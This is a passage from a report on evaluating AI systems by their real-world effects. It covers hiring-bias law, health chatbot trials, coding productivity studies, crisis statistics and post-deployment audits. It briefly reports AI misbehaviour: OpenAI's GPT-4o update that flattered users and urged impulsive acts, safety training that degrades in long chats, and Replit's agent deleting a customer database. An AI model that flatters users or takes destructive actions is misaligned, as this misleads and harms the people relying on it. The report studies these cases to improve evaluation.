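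### The federal retreat, the states and Europe

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had supported Mobley and cited its own guidance on measuring the impact of hiring software. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close workers' pending disparate impact complaints.

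An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, predicted fewer federal cases and more from states and private plaintiffs. The federal retreat does more damage where individuals cannot sue. Hospital patients, for example, cannot sue over unintended racial disparities under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes, because the Supreme Court ruled out such suits in 2001. Only agencies can act on those disparities, and the Justice Department repealed its own rules against them in December 2025.

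Some states have taken the opposite approach. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating. Since October, Connecticut has barred them from citing AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* say that in California the judge's June ruling means Workday may have to answer for its own conduct as an agent even where the employer would not be liable under state law. New York City has a milder rule. Employers that use automated hiring tools must publish a yearly audit with ratios like the one for the call centre, but the ratios don't have to reach 0.8. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, though the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

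The European legal term for disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*. An apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, regardless of the employer's intention, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court in Bologna applied this rule to an algorithm in 2020. The delivery company Deliveroo gave riders with high reliability scores first choice of shifts, and its software lowered the score of anyone who missed a booked shift, whatever the reason. The court held that treating all absences alike discriminated against riders who went on strike.

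### Quotas and inherited inequality

Critics say that an effects standard punishes employers for inequality they didn't cause. If a county's schools fail its Black children, an employer there may see a racial disparity on any reading test. The standard reply is that the justification step lets employers keep the test if their staff need to read well, and that other employers have no good reason to turn away applicants the schools failed. This is fair to employers, but it does nothing for applicants who were badly taught and want a job that requires reading.

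The other complaint is about quotas, because an employer can remove a disparity by hiring in proportion, without improving its test. The executive order cited this pressure towards racial balancing as a main reason for the federal retreat. New Haven, Connecticut, faced this pressure in 2003, when 16 of 25 white candidates and three of eight Black candidates passed an exam for fire captains, making the Black pass rate 0.59 times the white rate. The city feared an impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost an impact case.

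Defenders of the standard again point to the justification step, which lets a fire department keep a sound exam whatever the ratio. Title VII also does not require employers to give preferences to correct an imbalance, and it forbids them to adjust test scores by race. That answers the objection in principle, but proving that a test is sound costs money, so employers may be tempted to balance their numbers quietly instead. The temptation grows as courts demand more proof. In Title VII's first decade, courts required a strict "business necessity" even for seniority rules, according to *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022).

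A software vendor can spread the cost of a study across its customers. Suppose that a proper study of a screening tool costs $150,000. That is a lot for one fire department, but it comes to about $13 each for the more than 11,500 organisations that Workday says use its software. Workday also says that each customer configures the features for itself, so one study might not cover them all. Still, rerunning past applications through several versions of a tool costs a vendor far less than writing a new exam costs a city.

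The same vendor could set a lower pass mark for one group and hold the ratio of pass rates at exactly 0.8 for every customer. The pass rates would look acceptable, but the separate pass marks would violate the law against disparate treatment. An auditor who saw only the results could not tell this tool from one that had become fairer, and would need the design records to see how the vendor had reached the ratio.

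## Why results in testing differ from results in use

The argument for judging AI systems by their effects assumes that designers' intentions predict harm poorly. But few companies rely on intentions alone. They turn their intentions into tests and release the system once it passes, so the assumption has to hold even for companies that test carefully. The company behind the hospital's chatbot might have asked it 500 questions about opening hours and found every answer correct, and the man with chest pain would still have gone back to bed.

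### Health chatbots and the people who consult them

The fullest evidence comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from Oxford in 2024, of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

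The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

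When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the best course in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the best course about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

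| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition named in conversation | Best course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models named a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time in conversation, some 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the whole scenario. The rate in participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

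The first loss arose mostly because people ask different questions from those in a test. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

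Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors question them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and a case ready for diagnosis the *preformulation gap*. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. An exam question that supplies a finished history therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis. Models can be poor at that work. In the test reported in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models received details of cancer cases only on request, and several requested just one or two items before making a diagnosis.

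The second loss arose because people misread or ignored the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

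Experts can also follow advice they should reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians received a model's advice on skin conditions without being told that some of it was wrong. The advice made them more accurate overall, but it also led some of them to repeat the model's errors.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent where participants succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than people, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to how well people did on the same scenarios.

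The difference between 95 and 34 percent is for diagnosis, and it overstates the gap in safety. The man with chest pain had to decide whether to stay in bed or go to the emergency room, and the models alone were right about such decisions only 56 percent of the time. A developer who had tested the models on these decisions instead of on diagnosis would have had a warning before recruiting any participants. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and people in real pain may describe it better or worse than they did.

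### Later trials, and a test that was too harsh

The models in the Oxford trial are now old, but *MedRoundsQA* (2026) still cited the trial's figures in September 2026 as the reason to test chatbots in conversation. Later, larger trials have measured other things.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before or while suggesting diagnoses, and were on average about 28 percent more accurate. For 517 people whom a health professional had diagnosed, clinicians compared the chatbot's list of five possibilities with lists that other clinicians made from the same conversations. The chatbot's lists were more often right.

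This is a good result with real patients, and the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was already dated when the study ended in April 2026. It suggests that a chatbot can recover much of the first loss by asking questions. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what people did after reading them, so it provides little evidence about the second loss. The clinicians also worked from transcripts and could not ask their own questions.

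Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two structured agents to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared than those who used the chatbot, and clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. Participants were surveyed right after the conversation, before any of them had seen a doctor.

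In a smaller study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but 98 conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger. If one conversation in 100 needed stopping, there would still be a 37 percent chance of finding none among 98.

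Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's consumer health product 60 written cases in 16 variations each, and reported that it recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of the emergencies. They had instructed it to pick a letter from A to D, rely only on the message and ask no questions.

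Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five newer models the same asthma emergency in two formats, 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it in the first format and always did in the second, while two Claude models were right every time in both. Across 17 scenarios, messages written the way patients write raised accuracy from 63.6 to 70.1 percent.

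Three in ten answers were still wrong, and this study involved no patients. The researchers wrote the messages, two language models graded the replies, and ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, where the researchers worked. When they removed the exam format from the original test's prompts, some models improved and others got worse. So the 52 percent figure is a poor estimate of what happens to ChatGPT's users, and this study does not provide a better one.

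### Work as imagined and work as done

A test of one person with one chatbot still leaves out the workplace. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, distinguish *work as imagined* from *work as done*. The first is the work that designers and managers assume people do and that manuals describe, and the second is what people do with the time, staff and equipment they have. A hospital's manual may require a nurse to check every alert, but on a night when two colleagues are off sick, she checks only the ones that look serious. This may be why the ward copes, so departing from the manual isn't always a lapse. Designers tend to test against work as imagined because that version is written down.

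A Google system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes matched specialists in the laboratory but ran into problems in clinics. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Clinics then had to refer those patients to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone whose eyes were healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study to spare them the trip. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

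The software's accuracy held up better than its fit with the clinics. In a 2022 study of more than 7,600 patients at Thai primary care sites, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the system caught about 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with about 85 percent for retina specialists reading the same images. The laboratory tests had predicted the diagnoses well but had not covered lighting, bandwidth or bus fares, although people usually describe the Thai clinics simply as a failure in the field.

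Sometimes a model is less accurate in use than in testing. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) use the term *external validity* for the degree to which a model's performance carries over from controlled tests to other people and places. One example of low external validity is a model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that the model ranks every patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than every patient who doesn't. When Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it in 2021 on about 38,500 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, it scored 0.63. At the alert level they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Of the 2,552 patients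 with sepsis, it identified 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped.

### Software developers who thought they were faster

A measure can be a poor proxy for the goal, as health-care cost was for illness in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Research on AI coding tools often counts lines of code or finished changes. Both counts can rise without any gain, because a programmer can write the same program in more lines or split the same job into smaller changes.

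*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR fixed the tasks first and then measured how long they took. It asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. It then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

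The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Economists predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent. AI instead increased the developers' time by 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

Both the forecasts and the models' high benchmark scores were misleading here. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, because the developers knew their code unusually well and their projects had strict standards. The researchers also thought later models might speed up the same developers, which seems to have happened within months.

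METR (2026) reported results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. For ten of the original developers, tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For 47 new recruits, they took 4 percent less time (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context.

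METR itself called the new data very weak evidence of the size of the effect and thought that the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven-tenths of a developer's work and 50 percent on the rest. The true saving is:

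(0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 18.5%

If the developer submits only the first kind of task, the experiment measures a saving of 5 percent. In this case, the tool's popularity made a study of its effects inaccurate.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered to do. METR's own staff, who knew how far developers in an earlier study had misjudged themselves, gave the lowest estimates of value.

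An AI tool can also create problems for people other than its user. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data that the company Faros collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. A test that timed only the person writing the code would not have measured these increases. The data have no control group, so busier or riskier projects may explain part of the rise.

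### The GPT-4o update and harm that builds up

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered people. OpenAI said the update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In early May, OpenAI explained why it had released the update. It had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the company went ahead. Among other changes, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

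OpenAI's published rules already prohibited its models from flattering users, so anyone predicting the update's behaviour from the company's stated intention would have been wrong. The user trial involved real people in real conversations, unlike the exam questions in the Oxford study. It still failed because it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. OpenAI said it would in future treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, and would give more weight to what its testers noticed.

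Flattery may do little harm in one conversation but more over a hundred. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to versions of a model that either sought or avoided a personal relationship. The version that sought one made people feel better in the moment, but this effect shrank over successive sessions, and their psychological and social health did not improve. A one-afternoon experiment would have recorded only the immediate benefit. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering advice made people less willing to repair or maintain their relationships, and work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

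Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. In August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. A test that checks the reply to one alarming message will not detect a failure that appears only after two hundred messages.

### Which gaps better tests could close

These cases support a limited version of the premise. Designers' intentions and tests predicted effects fairly well when the tests included the users, the workplace and the outcome that mattered, and badly when they left any of these out. Much of the gap between results in testing and results in use therefore comes from faults in testing that companies could correct.

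The most obvious remedy is to test AI systems with people. Bean and colleagues recommend this before any public release in health care, and it need not be expensive. They paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 before fees and staff time. Such a trial should record what people do, because there is little evidence of this for self-diagnosis with chatbots. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, reports that the existing evidence rests largely on what people say they intend to do.

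Simulated patients are useful as a first step in testing. On 60 difficult cases in *MedRoundsQA*, junior doctors who questioned a simulated patient reached the right diagnosis in 29 and the models in about 16, so the method can reveal when a model asks poor questions. Testers can also make the patient vague or misleading while keeping the illness the same. But the Oxford results are a strong reason not to replace people with simulations, at least until someone shows that newer simulations predict what people do.

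Testers also need to know which people, tasks and outcomes to include. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to find out, called *context specification*. An organisation asks the people who will use, oversee or be affected by a system what matters to them, then turns their answers into things an evaluator can observe. In the paper's example, a railway operator wants software to rank job applicants. The question "Is it saving my staff time or creating rework?" becomes a measure of productivity, and a worry about lost skills becomes a measure of over-reliance.

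The organisation then writes down how the software might produce each effect. For instance, a recruiter short of time may read only the applications at the top of the list, so the ranking could determine who gets an interview even if the manual describes it as advisory. Finally, the organisation separates questions it can answer by examining the model's outputs from those that require watching people at work. Documents won't reveal informal workarounds, so somebody has to talk to the staff. Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process but do not test whether organisations that follow it make better predictions.

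Asking the switchboard operators who used to answer the phone at night would probably have helped the hospital. They could have explained that people who ask when the heart clinic opens are often deciding whether to come in. A test with fifty volunteers, using invented symptoms, would then have been enough to show that a correct answer about opening hours could lead someone to stay at home.

Other gaps will remain however good the tests are. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would hurt about 100 people among ten million, but a trial the size of Oxford's would have only about a 1 percent chance of including even one of them. A month-long trial also can't find damage that takes a year to appear. And people's habits change once a tool is familiar. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.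 METR's developers came to avoid working without AI, and the hospital's nurses might start sending patients to the chatbot on busy nights. Testers could not have studied these habits before release because the habits did not exist yet.

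## Observing effects after release and tracing their causes

Some habits form only once people have an AI system, so investigators have to study them after release. They then have to test the third premise of the argument for judging by effects, that observers can trace what happens in use back to the system. A hospital that follows up its patients can easily count those who stayed at home, but finding out how many stayed because of the chatbot is much harder.

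For one patient, let *Y*(1) be what happens if she uses the chatbot and *Y*(0) what happens if she doesn't. The deployed effect on her is:

effect = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

For a group of users, the deployed effect is the average of these differences. The hospital can observe the first term but never the second, because nobody who used the chatbot on a given night also lived through that night without it. Statisticians call this missing outcome the *counterfactual*.

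The first section's figure of six extra patients at home relies on a comparison with the 40 people who needed emergency care and rang the switchboard in an earlier year, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the chatbot's users without it. If those callers were older or more worried than the chatbot's users, the figure is wrong. The comparison also needs a definite alternative to the chatbot. The hospital might otherwise have kept its switchboard, bought a rival's chatbot or left patients to search the web, and the same ten patients at home could imply a different effect in each case.

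### Ways to estimate the missing outcome

A randomised trial is the best way to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. The hospital could send each night-time visitor to the chatbot or the switchboard at random. The two groups would then be alike on average in age, illness and worry, so a large enough difference in how many stayed at home would be due to the chatbot. But with only 40 emergencies in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of six or more about one time in ten.

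Even a large trial gives only an average effect and does not identify the people affected. If a trial confirmed the figure of six extra patients, the man with chest pain might still be one of the four who would have stayed at home anyway. A trial also covers only the people who join it and the weeks it lasts, and it can miss effects that spread beyond the chatbot's users. If the chatbot takes half the calls, the switchboard answers the rest faster, so the comparison group's experience changes too.

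Companies often release a product to some places or users before others, and such a *staged rollout* can serve as a rough trial. Suppose that the share of emergency patients who stay at home rises from 10 to 25 percent after the hospital installs its chatbot. Over the same months it rises from 10 to 15 percent at a second hospital that still has only a switchboard, because a bus strike makes travel harder. The estimated effect is:

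(25% − 10%) − (15% − 10%) = 10 percentage points

That is four extra patients out of 40, not six. The calculation assumes the strike affected both towns equally, which is a matter of judgment unless somebody chose at random which hospital went first.

Comparisons between users and non-users are cheaper and much easier to get wrong, because people choose whether to use a product. Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on loneliness and a fifth of adults are lonely. If half of lonely adults and a tenth of other adults use it, about 56 percent of users will be lonely, compared with about 12 percent of non-users. A researcher can adjust for age, income and earlier loneliness, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

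Investigating a single case shows details that averages hide. An investigator who reads the conversation and interviews the family can learn what the chatbot wrote, whether the patient believed it and what he did next. That is enough to establish that a hazard exists, and often how to remove it. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the AI system, though how much weaker depends on the harm. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, nobody needed a comparison group to identify the cause, because a live database rarely disappears unless someone or something deletes it. But patients stayed at home with chest pain long before chatbots existed, so a patient who did so after consulting one might have stayed at home anyway.

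### Deaths that would occur anyway

The same problem arises, with far more at stake, when a chatbot's user dies by suicide. UN News (2025) gives the worldwide rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the last year for which the World Health Organization (WHO) had collected data. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, that they die by suicide at this rate, and that the chatbot has no effect on it. The expected number of deaths among its users in one week is:

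1,200,000,000 × (8.9 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 2,050

This is only a rough figure. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) notes that the rate is age-standardised, meaning it is adjusted to a standard mix of ages. A chatbot's users have a different mix, with few small children. Rates also differ by region, from 4.0 per 100,000 in the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region to 11.5 in Africa. Applying those two rates to all the users gives about 920 and 2,650 deaths a week.

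On these assumptions, people who used the chatbot that week would die by suicide every day even if it had no influence on anyone, and some of them would have written to it about their distress. Their deaths alone therefore show neither that the chatbot does harm nor that it is harmless. If it raised or lowered its users' risk by 5 percent, about 100 more or fewer people would die each week, a difference of more than 5,000 a year. The weekly total would be about 2,150 at the higher risk and 1,950 at the lower. Both lie well inside the range that the regional rates allow, so a count of deaths could not distinguish a dangerous product from a protective one.

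A company accused over one death cannot use this arithmetic as a defence, because it concerns the total number of deaths and not the individual case. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is evidence of a serious fault, regardless of how many people would have died that week without the chatbot.

### OpenAI's crisis figures

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure meant over a million people a week (Çelebi, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15%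 of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025).

These figures are a useful measure of how often people in distress use ChatGPT, but they don't show its effect on them, because OpenAI gave no comparable rate for people who don't use it or for the same people before they started using it. The million may include some people whom ChatGPT made worse, some whom it helped, and many who would have been in the same state without it.

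OpenAI also warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results a great deal. Suppose that 0.05 percent of users are at risk, and that the software catches four-fifths of them but also wrongly flags 0.11 percent of everyone else, or about one person in 900. It will then flag 0.15 percent of all users, three times the true share.

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65 percent. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Both figures measure how closely the model's replies match OpenAI's own account of desired behaviour, which in this report's terms is the designers' intention. The improvements are a good reason to expect less harm, but OpenAI did not report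 what users did after reading the better replies.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Loneliness is common and people can report it in surveys, so researchers can study it in trials. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The comparison group shows that the effect is real, but the researchers took most of their measurements right after the conversation.

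In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 adults. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to have some early advantages over text, but these shrank among the heaviest users. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

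News stories tended to report the finding about heavy use, but the researchers did not randomise how long people talked to the chatbot. Participants chose this themselves beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, as in the hypothetical companion chatbot example above. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of chatbot but could not show whether using one is better than using none. Together with the month-long study of relationship-seeking models described in the previous section, these trials support a claim of short-term relief but leave the long-term effect on loneliness open.

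### Usage logs

Other evidence can suggest questions for trials to test. A provider can begin with its logs, which record what people ask. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them one by one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clio groups similar conversations and then has Claude write a label for each group. Clio is meant to find uses that nobody thought to look for. If applied to the hospital's chatbot, it might reveal a group of night-time questions about the heart clinic from people who mention pain.

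However, a log ends when the conversation does, so the man with chest pain leaves the same record as someone who wanted an appointment and got a useful answer. Logs can show that an unplanned use exists and how common it is, but someone still has to find out what the users did next.

### Reports from users

Dai and colleagues propose that people should be able to report bad experiences with a system to one place, where an administrator combines the reports and acts on patterns. Their model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, run by US health agencies. People fall ill after vaccination for many reasons, so no single report is evidence against a vaccine, and officials look for an illness that appears more often than its usual rate. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports indicated that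 the extra risk was limited to younger men.

That method depends on two kinds of information that are mostly missing for chatbots. First, health agencies know roughly how many people received each vaccine and how often the illness occurs without it. Second, each vaccination has a date, so a cluster of illness in the following days stands out. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year has no comparable moment of exposure.

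Complaints about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update spread across social media before the company withdrew it. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts combined these reports in a crude way, and that the complaints also spread because the flattery was widespread and often funny. Around the same time, Reddit users described people who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation, but these accounts drew no comparable response. Dai and colleagues speculate that individual stories are less persuasive than a visible wave of complaints, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to address.

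Reports are biased towards harms that people notice and connect to the system. A nurse who corrects notes written by software can see that the software keeps getting medication schedules wrong. But a patient who stayed at home because of a correct answer about opening hours has no reason to complain about the answer, even if staying at home harmed them.

### Audits of systems in use

An audit tests a system deliberately instead of waiting for reports. It needs an agreed standard, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because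 they defined fairness differently, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026).

Auditors on a company's own staff can examine its training data and the inside of its models, while outside researchers can usually only send inputs and read the outputs. An outsider could ask the hospital's chatbot a thousand questions about chest pain and learn how it replies, but would not learn how many patients had received those replies.

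### Harm without a fault

Once investigators know that a system does harm, they still have to find out how. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates three routes to harm and gives a formula for the expected loss from each, where the bar means "given":

- *Failure:* P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity
- *Intended behaviour:* P(harm from correct behaviour) × average severity
- *Misuse:* P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × average severity

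Suppose that one of the six extra patients stayed at home because the chatbot gave the wrong hours for the emergency room, and the other five because it correctly said that the heart clinic was closed. A perfectly accurate chatbot would have saved only the first patient. Saving the other five would have required a different design, such as one that puts a line about emergencies under every answer.

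The boundary between intended behaviour and misuse is less clear. Srivastava defines misuse as use for an unintended purpose. The man with chest pain used a correct answer to make a decision the designers hadn't planned for, so his case could count as either. The analyst's choice of category matters little for prevention, as long as they don't leave the case out because the chatbot worked as designed.

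R-BED also defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated baseline, which applies this section's definition of an effect to losses. Incremental loss is negative when a system prevents more loss than it causes. Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested whether using the framework improves decisions.

Harm can also arise when each part of a system works acceptably on its own. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, software from a second firm classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model from another source writes a reply based on that classification. His moment of stress leads to a formal report to his employer.

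Testing each part separately might not predict this, because the classifier's output depends on what the first component retrieved. It is also hard to say afterwards who should fix the problem, because each firm sees only the part it runs, and opening one component to inspection doesn't reveal how the others changed its inputs. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine the chain of interactions as well as its parts. In the example, an auditor could rerun the same message without the retrieved history and see whether the classifier still reports a crisis. Investigators could then observe the counterfactual for the software, though not for the patient, whose experience can't be repeated.

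Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, trace effects further, into people's work and lives. They call a model's immediate outputs *primary* effects, the changes in what people do *secondary* effects, and the longer-run results for organisations and society *tertiary* effects. In their example, school leaders and teachers worry that staff and students will defer to a classroom chatbot, so evaluators define "over-reliance" by observable behaviour, such as whether teachers still review material before using it. They then test the chatbot with people in realistic conditions, analyse and explain the results, and keep monitoring after release. The process has six stages. The first is the context specification that Holmes and colleagues described, and the last continues that work during deployment.

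Observing a system in use would catch harms that logs and benchmarks miss, but Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many teams could not sustain this work alone. Even if evaluators saw teachers reviewing less material, that would not establish that the chatbot was responsible, because the teachers' workload might have grown that year. To establish the cause, the evaluators would also need to observe similar classrooms without the chatbot.

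### What companies disclosed about 1,901 incidents

Public databases collect cases, mostly from press reports, of harm done by AI systems. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these databases in *Whose Risks Count?* to examine whether companies tell investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems do. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and the filings containing these disclosures are among the few public records of AI risks that companies must keep.

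The researchers combined three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. Claude Opus 5.5 read each incident's records and assigned the incident one of 24 risk types, with a quotation to support the choice. It sorted passages from the filings in the same way. A smaller model recoded a tenth of the incidents. On 100 incidents, Opus agreed closely with a human coder, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

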